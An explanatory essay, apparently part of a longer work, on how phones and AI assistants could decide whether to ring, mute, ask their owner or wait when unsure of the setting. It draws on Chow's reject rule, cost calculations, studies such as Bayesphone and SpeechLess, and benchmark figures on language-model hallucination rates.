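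Unmuting a phone may be easier to forget than muting it, since the start of a meeting comes with reminders, such as a chair asking for quiet, and the end may not. Dr. Drang writes that he mutes his phone for meetings and films but "almost always" forgets to unmute it. He wanted a mute that would expire after a set time, as his old Nokia phone had offered. A timer solves this problem but doesn't help someone who forgets to mute the phone in the first place.

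Whether the owner has already silenced the phone is also a cue, and it can reverse an agent's decision. If people silence their phones at 90% of funerals and for 20% of the rest of the time, a phone still set to ring lowers the odds that its owner is at a funeral by a factor of eight, from about one in 4,000 to one in 32,000. A quiet church and no movement are together 50 times as likely at a funeral as elsewhere, but they raise the probability only to about 0.16%. This is below the 0.5% threshold, so the phone should ring. If the owner forgets to silence the phone at half of all funerals, the probability is about 0.8%, and the phone should mute. Automatic muting is therefore most useful to forgetful people, and a careful owner may be better off without it.

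Declared settings can also help callers decide whether to call. Avrahami and colleagues asked 26 people whether they would want a call or a voicemail in various situations, while others played callers with messages to deliver. Receivers wanted a call about 50% of the time, and callers chose to call about 60% of the time. Callers matched the receivers' wishes better when they knew where the receiver was or whether she was alone. Another 12 callers, who knew only whether her ringer was on, also did better than those who knew nothing.

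However, the callers did about equally well whether the ringer was loud or silent, so the researchers suggest that simply drawing attention to the receiver's situation may have helped. The calls were imaginary, and the analysis left out four people who chose to call every time, though real callers who did the same would defeat the system. Avrahami and colleagues also counted unwanted calls and missed ones equally, but acknowledged that one might be much worse than the other.

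A venue's staff know more reliably than any phone can infer that a performance is in progress. ABC News notes that the Philharmonic already played a recorded announcement, read by the actor Alec Baldwin, asking people to silence their phones. The owner of the iPhone thought he had done so. He had remembered to use the switch, but this explicit instruction failed because the switch did not work in Apple's software the way he expected.

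Slipped Disc raises the idea of blocking phone signals in the hall and includes the objection that people on call could not then attend. Blocking signals wouldn't have prevented this interruption either, since an alarm needs no network. A "performance in progress" signal that phones recognised could have switched the alarm to vibration, but, as with the fake church signal, the phone would need some way to check who had sent it.

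### Who should set the default

The maker has to choose a default because many people never change one. Hockenberry observed that his feature would be most useful to people who don't know the Settings app exists. A maker can also compare outcomes across millions of phones, which no user can do. But the maker's interests differ from users' interests. Apple, for example, turned on video reactions by default, probably so that people would find them.

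Users know things that the maker and the venue don't, such as that a daughter is in labour. They are worse at anticipating the occasions when their settings will matter, and a phone that rings in a full hall mostly disturbs other people. Permission given in advance is also weak evidence of what someone wants later. A person who lets a cooking app override silent mode is probably thinking about cooking at home, and may not remember the permission when a timer goes off in a theatre.

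The host of an occasion, such as a concert hall or a bereaved family, knows the setting and can speak for the people present, but doesn't know why each guest has kept a phone on. Human hosts can also fail to act. The Philharmonic said the ushers, who worked for Lincoln Center, should have stepped in.

For ringing, it makes sense to let the host's signal set the default and the user make exceptions for particular callers. The maker then decides only what happens when neither has stated a preference. A user's exception carries less weight for recording, because wanting a recording doesn't give her the consent of the people in it. The host, or anyone being recorded, should be able to refuse. Hosts should not be able to block emergency calls. A concert hall can reasonably ask for silence, but it should not be able to stop a watch from calling an ambulance for someone who has collapsed.

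## Abstaining, asking and choosing quieter actions

When the evidence is unclear, a phone can sometimes abstain instead of relying on a default or a guess. *Abstention* means leaving the choice to a person, postponing it or taking a fallback action. The phone could ask its owner whether she is at a funeral, hold a message until she gets up, or tap her wrist instead of ringing. These options are often better than either ringing or muting, but a badly chosen question can do as much harm as the ringtone it was meant to prevent.

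### Chow's rule

In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline to decide. The first paper was about machines that recognise written characters, which can either guess at a smudged letter or set it aside for a person to read. Suppose a wrong guess costs 1 and setting the letter aside costs *c*. Chow's rule is to set the letter aside whenever the machine's best guess has an expected cost of at least *c*.

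If there are only two possible answers, the machine should therefore decide only when one of them has a probability above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of *c* = 0.2, where the machine decides if the probability of a given answer is above 80% or below 20% and declines in between. If *c* is above 0.5, the machine should never decline, because the more probable answer is wrong at most half the time.

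The same reasoning works when the errors have different costs. If the cost is 200 for ringing at a funeral and 1 for missing an ordinary call, and *p* is the probability of a funeral, then the expected cost is 200*p* for ringing and 1 − *p* for muting. If declining to decide has a cost of 0.5, the phone should decline whenever both expected costs are above 0.5, which is when *p* is between 0.25% and 50%. The quiet church, at 1.2%, is in that range.

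For this, the phone only has to estimate the probability closely enough to place it on the right side of each cut-off. But poor calibration can put an estimate on the wrong side of a 0.25% cut-off as easily as it could with the muting threshold. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the probabilities contain significant errors. Fumera and colleagues proposed a separate cut-off for each class.

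Researchers in *selective classification* judge a system that can abstain by its *coverage*, the share of cases it decides, and its error rate on those cases. A designer can plot accuracy against the share of cases rejected and choose an acceptable point on the curve. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) covers this kind of plot.

For a phone, these two figures can be badly misleading. The hypothetical phone in the first section made 28 mistakes in 1,000 calls, 24 of which were ordinary calls that it treated as sensitive. Suppose it now declines to classify 100 calls, including 25 of the 28 it got wrong. Its coverage is 90%, and its error rate on the remaining calls falls from 2.8% to 0.3%. But the phone must still either ring or stay silent for each of the 100 undecided calls. If it stays silent for all of them, and 87 are ordinary, it now silences 89 ordinary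 calls in total instead of 24.

Abstaining is a third action with its own drawbacks, which depend on what the system does when it doesn't decide. A smudged letter can be set aside for a clerk, but a caller gives up or reaches voicemail within about half a minute. A phone that abstains on a call has in effect muted it, which is the "do least" kind of conservative default. Some systems can abstain briefly without bothering anyone, as PRISM does when it runs a slower second check on borderline cases, but they still need a fallback if that check is inconclusive.

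### What a question costs

A phone that is unsure what setting it is in can ask its owner. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining varies with what the system observes, so a phone could assign a higher cost to questions at night. But the cost of a question also depends on the setting, and the phone would be asking because it didn't know the setting. A question read aloud is harmless in a kitchen but as disruptive as a ringtone at a funeral.

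The phone can still average error costs over the possibilities. Suppose an urgent call arrives when the probability of a funeral is 5%. The error cost is 200 for ringing at a funeral and 20 for missing the call anywhere else. Correct actions again have an error cost of zero. The phone could ask its owner by tapping her wrist and letting her answer with a finger, or it could ask aloud. For now, assume that she always answers and that the phone then does the right thing.

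| Action | Cost at a funeral | Cost elsewhere | Expected cost at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 200 | 0 | 10 |
| Mute | 0 | 20 | 19 |
| Ask with a silent tap | 5 | 0.5 | About 0.7 |
| Ask aloud | 200 | 0.5 | About 10.5 |

The tap is far better than ringing or muting, and is the best choice at any probability from about 0.3% to 80%. The spoken question is slightly worse than ringing, even though it always gets a truthful answer.

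That result doesn't depend on the numbers. Let a question cost *a* at a funeral and *b* elsewhere, and suppose it is at least as disruptive as a ring, so that *a* ≥ 200. Whatever happens after the answer can't have a cost below zero. The expected cost of asking is therefore at least

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* ≥ *p* × 200

and the right-hand side is the expected cost of ringing. A question as disruptive as a ring can never beat ringing, however unsure the phone is and however reliable the answer. By the time the owner says she is at a funeral, everyone there has already heard the question. To be worth asking, a question must be quieter than the action it might prevent, or come earlier.

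### When nobody answers

When an owner doesn't answer, the phone still has to choose between ringing and muting. Suppose the owner answers half of all taps, wherever she is. If the phone rings after an unanswered tap, the expected cost of asking rises from 0.7 to about 5.7, still well below the 10 for ringing at once. If it mutes instead, the cost is about 10.2, slightly worse than ringing at once. How much asking helps can therefore depend on a fallback that the owner may not know about.

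The lack of an answer can also be evidence. Suppose the owner answers 80% of taps in ordinary settings but only 20% at funerals, where she keeps still. An unanswered tap then raises the probability of a funeral from 5% to about 17%. For an urgent call with these costs, the threshold for muting is 9.1%, so the phone should ring if it hasn't tapped her but stay silent after an unanswered tap. Under this rule, the expected total cost of asking is about 4.5, compared with 8.7 if the phone rings after every unanswered tap. If the phone is in a coat on a hook, however, nobody feels the tap in either setting. The lack of an answer is then not evidence of a funeral, and the phone should ring.

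In *Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026), a system for checking migraine warnings, asking a question costs the same whether or not a migraine is coming. When a fitness tracker flags a possible migraine, Hermes asks the wearer about symptoms such as sensitivity to light, using a language model to word the questions. It updates the probability of a migraine after each answer. Chakraborty sets the cost of a false warning at 5, a missed migraine at 3 and a question at 0.5.

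Chow's rule is easy to apply because it assigns a constant penalty to asking. If one question always gave a conclusive answer, asking would be worthwhile at any probability between 17% and 90%. Real answers are less conclusive, and Hermes asks between 20% and 70%. A constant penalty is reasonable for migraines because a question on a phone screen is a similar nuisance whether or not the person has one, although a lit screen may hurt someone whose migraine has begun. It would be a poor fit for a phone at a possible funeral, where the main danger of asking is that the question could interrupt the service.

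Chakraborty tested Hermes on one woman for 60 days. The tracker raised 47 warnings, 18 of them before real migraines. According to the main results table, Hermes relayed 16 of those 18 warnings and only two of the 29 false ones. That makes 18 alerts, but the same table lists a total of 16.

Before one of the two missed migraines, Hermes began asking questions at 11:50 p.m., and the participant answered one of three before she fell asleep. The migraine started at 6:30 a.m. She answered 78% of questions overall, and most of those she missed came while she was asleep or working intensely. If other people behave similarly, an agent will get the fewest answers when people least want to be interrupted.

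Hermes's fallback depends on the stakes. If the probability is still neither high nor low after five questions, it gives no migraine warning. For a possible heart problem, Chakraborty proposes that it refer the case to a clinician.

### Asking before the meeting begins

A phone can avoid asking during a funeral by asking beforehand. Horvitz, Koch and colleagues (2005), in *Bayesphone*, describe a prototype from Microsoft Research that did this for meetings. It first estimated the expected cost of interruption (ECI), which is the cost of letting a call ring during a meeting in the user's calendar:

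ECI = *p*(attend) × average cost during the meeting + (1 − *p*(attend)) × usual cost at that time

The expected cost of interruption (ECI) is an average of the user's dollar prices for three levels of interruption, as in Horvitz and Apacible's earlier software. Bayesphone estimated the probability of each level, and of the user attending an appointment, with two models trained on 559 calendar appointments. On 100 other appointments, the models classified attendance with 92% accuracy and the level of interruption cost with 81% accuracy. Users also set a price for sending each group of callers to voicemail, and the phone rang only when that price exceeded the ECI.

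Bayesphone then calculated whether to ask the user if she would attend. The expected value of information (EVI) is how much the answer would reduce the total cost of calls during the meeting, minus the cost of asking:

EVI = call costs without asking − expected call costs after the answer − cost of asking

Suppose a user has a 60% chance of attending a meeting. A ring would cost $10 if she attends and $1 if she doesn't, so the expected cost of interruption (ECI) is $6.40 per call. Two calls are expected during the meeting, and each would cost $4 to delay. If the phone doesn't ask whether she will attend, it sends both calls to voicemail, at a cost of $8. If it asks and she says yes, it does the same. If she says no, it lets both ring, at a cost of $2. The expected cost with her answer is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2, or $5.60, so the answer is worth $8 − $5.60, or $2.40.

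Whether that is enough depends on when the phone asks. Horvitz and colleagues set the cost of asking equal to the ECI just before the meeting. If this is $1, because she is probably at her desk, asking yields a net gain of $1.40. If the phone asked the same question during the meeting, with a tone as disruptive as a ring, asking would cost $6.40, a net loss of $4.

Phones at the time were too weak for these calculations, so a desktop computer did them in advance and copied the results to the phone. The phone played a special tone and showed its best guess about attendance, which the user could confirm or change. If the user didn't reply within three minutes, the phone followed a rule that the computer had already worked out for that case.

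The evidence that Bayesphone worked is slight. Two members of the research team used it for four months and said that it performed well overall, but there was no formal evaluation. They needed less than 15 minutes to set the costs and about two hours to label past calendar events for the models.

Asking early also requires a sign that something is about to happen. Bayesphone could ask about "St Mary's, 2pm" while the owner was parking her car, but it could not ask in advance about an evening in a kitchen with four friends that turns into a wake. Knowing that she is attending an event may not be enough to decide whether to interrupt her, since the event could be a choir committee meeting. Bayesphone could also ask how disruptive an interruption would be, if the answer was worth bothering her again.

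### Matching the action to the doubt

Agents can do more than ring, mute or ask. In their 2001 essay, Bellotti and Edwards say the user's control should depend on how much doubt there is about what she wants. If the doubt is slight, the system may act, but it must give her an effective way to correct the result. If the doubt is significant, it must let her confirm the action first. If there is no real basis for a guess, it should offer her a choice of actions.

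They illustrate this with Microsoft Word's automatic corrections, which infuriated most people they knew, partly because the changes were so hard to stop or undo. By their rule, Word handled slight doubt tolerably, since its simple corrections were usually right, but it offered nothing for greater doubt. They define effective control by how easily the user gets the result she wants, so a system can satisfy the rule without asking many questions.

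When there is only slight doubt, software can act and let the user correct any mistake. This rule works well for text because a writer can restore a changed word. It works less well for a phone near a church. A 1.2% chance of a funeral would ordinarily count as slight doubt, so the phone could ring under this rule, but its owner could not undo the interruption. Bellotti and Edwards insist that systems must be able to defer to users over capturing information and mediating between people, where the results are less obvious than a badly formatted document. A designer could go a little further and base the form of control on both the amount of doubt and whether the user can reverse the action. For example, an agent could file a voicemail on a fairly weak guess but ask before emailing a transcript.

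A phone can vibrate instead of ringing, without first waiting for its owner to answer a tap. Suppose that vibrating for an incoming call has a cost of 15 at a funeral, and that elsewhere the owner misses one urgent call in ten because she doesn't feel the vibration. At a 5% chance of a funeral, the expected cost is about 2.7. That is higher than the 0.7 for a tap that always gets an answer, but lower than the 5.7 for a tap that gets an answer half the time and leads to a ring otherwise. The advantage depends on where the phone is, since vibrating on a wooden pew can be nearly as loud as ringing.

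A silent question is little use if the owner has to answer it aloud. In *SpeechLess*, Kim, Jadeja and colleagues (2026) present an assistant that lets people choose how much to say. They first had people wear Meta's smart glasses for a week, and found that wearers avoided speaking to the glasses in libraries and classes even when they wanted help. A SpeechLess user can say "When does the next M11 bus arrive?", just "bus?", or nothing at all. The assistant infers the rest from the user's location, what they are looking at, and what they have asked there before. If it is unsure, it asks the user to confirm its guess with a yes or no.

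In a laboratory test with 18 people, short requests used about half as many words as full ones. The assistant answered correctly 95.4% of the time with full requests, 86.7% with short ones and 83.3% when the user said nothing. Silence therefore more than tripled the error rate, to 16.7%. That rate may be acceptable for looking up a bus timetable, but it would be too high for deciding whether to send a message to a bereaved family. Seven participants preferred short requests, six preferred full ones and five preferred silence.

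SpeechLess lets the user, who knows the setting, decide how much noise to make, so the assistant can be discreet without inferring the setting. Most of the designs so far lack this useful feature. But the test took place in three mock locations and used memories that the researchers had stored in advance. An assistant that relies on a user's routine will have little information to use at a funeral, because most people rarely attend one and have few past requests to repeat there.

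### Waiting for a better moment

An agent can delay a reminder, even if it can't delay a phone call. *Using Context-Aware Computing to Reduce the Perceived Burden of Interruptions* (Ho and Intille, 2005) tested whether people mind messages less when they are already switching activities. Twenty-five people carried a handheld computer for a working day and wore motion sensors on an ankle and a thigh. Every 10 to 20 minutes, the computer prompted them to rate how receptive they were to a phone call or a reminder, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Some prompts came at random, and others came just after the person had changed between sitting and standing or between sitting and walking.

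The average rating was 3.34 at changes of activity and 2.83 at random times. People left 9.4% of prompts unanswered on average. Counting every unanswered prompt as "not at all receptive" lowered the averages to 3.00 and 2.57, but the difference remained. It also remained when the researchers allowed for sensor errors. About 9% of the changes the software detected were not real or were of a different kind.

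The cheap sensors gave a modest average gain of half a point, but they still led to some badly timed interruptions. One participant, who was leading a board discussion with colleagues and clients, kept getting up to write on a whiteboard and sitting down again. The device treated each movement as a break between tasks and interrupted repeatedly. The same problem occurred when a researcher walked over to a patient and sat down to perform tests.

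Similar mistakes would happen at a funeral, where mourners stand for a hymn and sit down afterwards, and a pallbearer gets up and starts walking at what may be the worst moment for an interruption. Ho and Intille ask whether a few badly timed, memorable prompts might outweigh the average improvement over months of use. When a ring at a funeral is 200 times as bad as a missed call, they easily could.

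Waiting still makes sense if the agent waits for the right change. An agent with a reminder about groceries could hold it until the owner has left the church and walked for several minutes, and the delay would do almost no harm if the shop is open until nine. The agent would need a deadline after which it delivers the reminder quietly, because otherwise it might hold the message until the shop has shut.

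### Whether asking is a burden or an excuse

People may tire of questions before they benefit much from them. Bellotti and Edwards anticipate the complaint that a system that can't act alone will constantly annoy its user with queries. But the quiet-church cues come with only about 2% of calls, so a phone that receives ten calls a day would ask about once every five days. For 81 ordinary calls with those cues, one of them at a funeral, a tap each time costs 45 in total if the owner always answers. Muting them all costs 80, and letting them all ring costs 200.

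Those figures don't account for how people react to 80 unnecessary questions. If the feature's future benefits are worth 300 and needless muting never makes the owner switch it off, asking is better than muting only when fewer than about one question in 700 does. Few designers could be confident that the rate is that low. Hermes asked about two and a half questions a day for 60 days, but its only participant had frequent migraines and a strong interest in the answers.

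A designer can reduce the number of questions by having the phone ask once for a whole occasion, as Bayesphone did, instead of once for each call. The phone can also remember that last week's visit to St Mary's was for choir practice, although it should not assume the same of every later visit. Or it can ask only when the answer could change what it does. If a caller's message can wait until the evening, for example, the phone can take it without asking anyone.

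Asking the owner to decide also shifts the blame to her. If she taps "yes" and the phone then rings during a eulogy, the maker can say that she chose it. Otter defended itself in a similar way in the Bilzerian case. An owner who gets a question as she walks into a church may have two seconds to answer, and may not know what the phone will do with her reply. She may dismiss the question as thoughtlessly as people dismiss the pre-call alerts that Snell described. Bayesphone shows its best guess, which makes answering quick but also makes it easy to confirm a wrong guess without reading it. The phone shouldn't treat such an answer as certain.

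However, the owner is often the best person to decide, because she knows whether she is a widow or an undertaker and whether her son's flight is late. Bellotti and Edwards want systems to keep users accountable for actions that affect other people, which requires users to have a real part in those actions. It seems fair to hold an owner responsible for her answer if she had time to think, understood what would follow and had a reasonable alternative. If the question times out, the maker should be responsible for what happens next, because the maker chose it.

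Even a careful answer from the owner isn't enough to permit recording, since she can't consent for the others. After a meeting ends, a note-taker would have to stop and ask everyone still present before continuing, which is slower than asking the host.

### How often language models guess

An assistant built on a language model has to recognise that it doesn't know something before it can ask. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures a related behaviour with factual questions in fields such as law and health. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't fully correct, which includes wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. If a model doesn't answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means that it answered about 24 of the 40 wrongly and gave a partial answer or declined on the other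 16.

Current models differ greatly on this measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, both at their highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On the same version of the test, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%. Caution didn't prevent a high score, since Carbon led the overall ranking, which adds points for correct answers and deducts them for wrong ones.

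The habit can also change quickly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% to 51% between one OpenAI model and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A designer who relies on an assistant to admit ignorance would have to retest it after every model change.

These rates may not apply to social settings. A factual question has a settled answer, whereas five colleagues may not yet have decided whether their meeting is over. The test's scoring would also be wrong for most agents. It deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, and nothing for declining, so a model maximizes its score by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A phone that should mute at a 0.5% chance of a funeral would ring at nearly every funeral if it acted on the likelier answer.

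The test also doesn't penalize declining, but an assistant that won't decide about a call leaves the caller waiting. A model with a rate of 4% might therefore make an assistant that asks too often or stays silent when someone needs help, while a model with a rate of 59% might still ask sensibly if its instructions spell out the harm a wrong ring would do. To find out, testers would have to give the models uncertain settings, let them act, ask or wait, and penalize each choice according to where the user really was.
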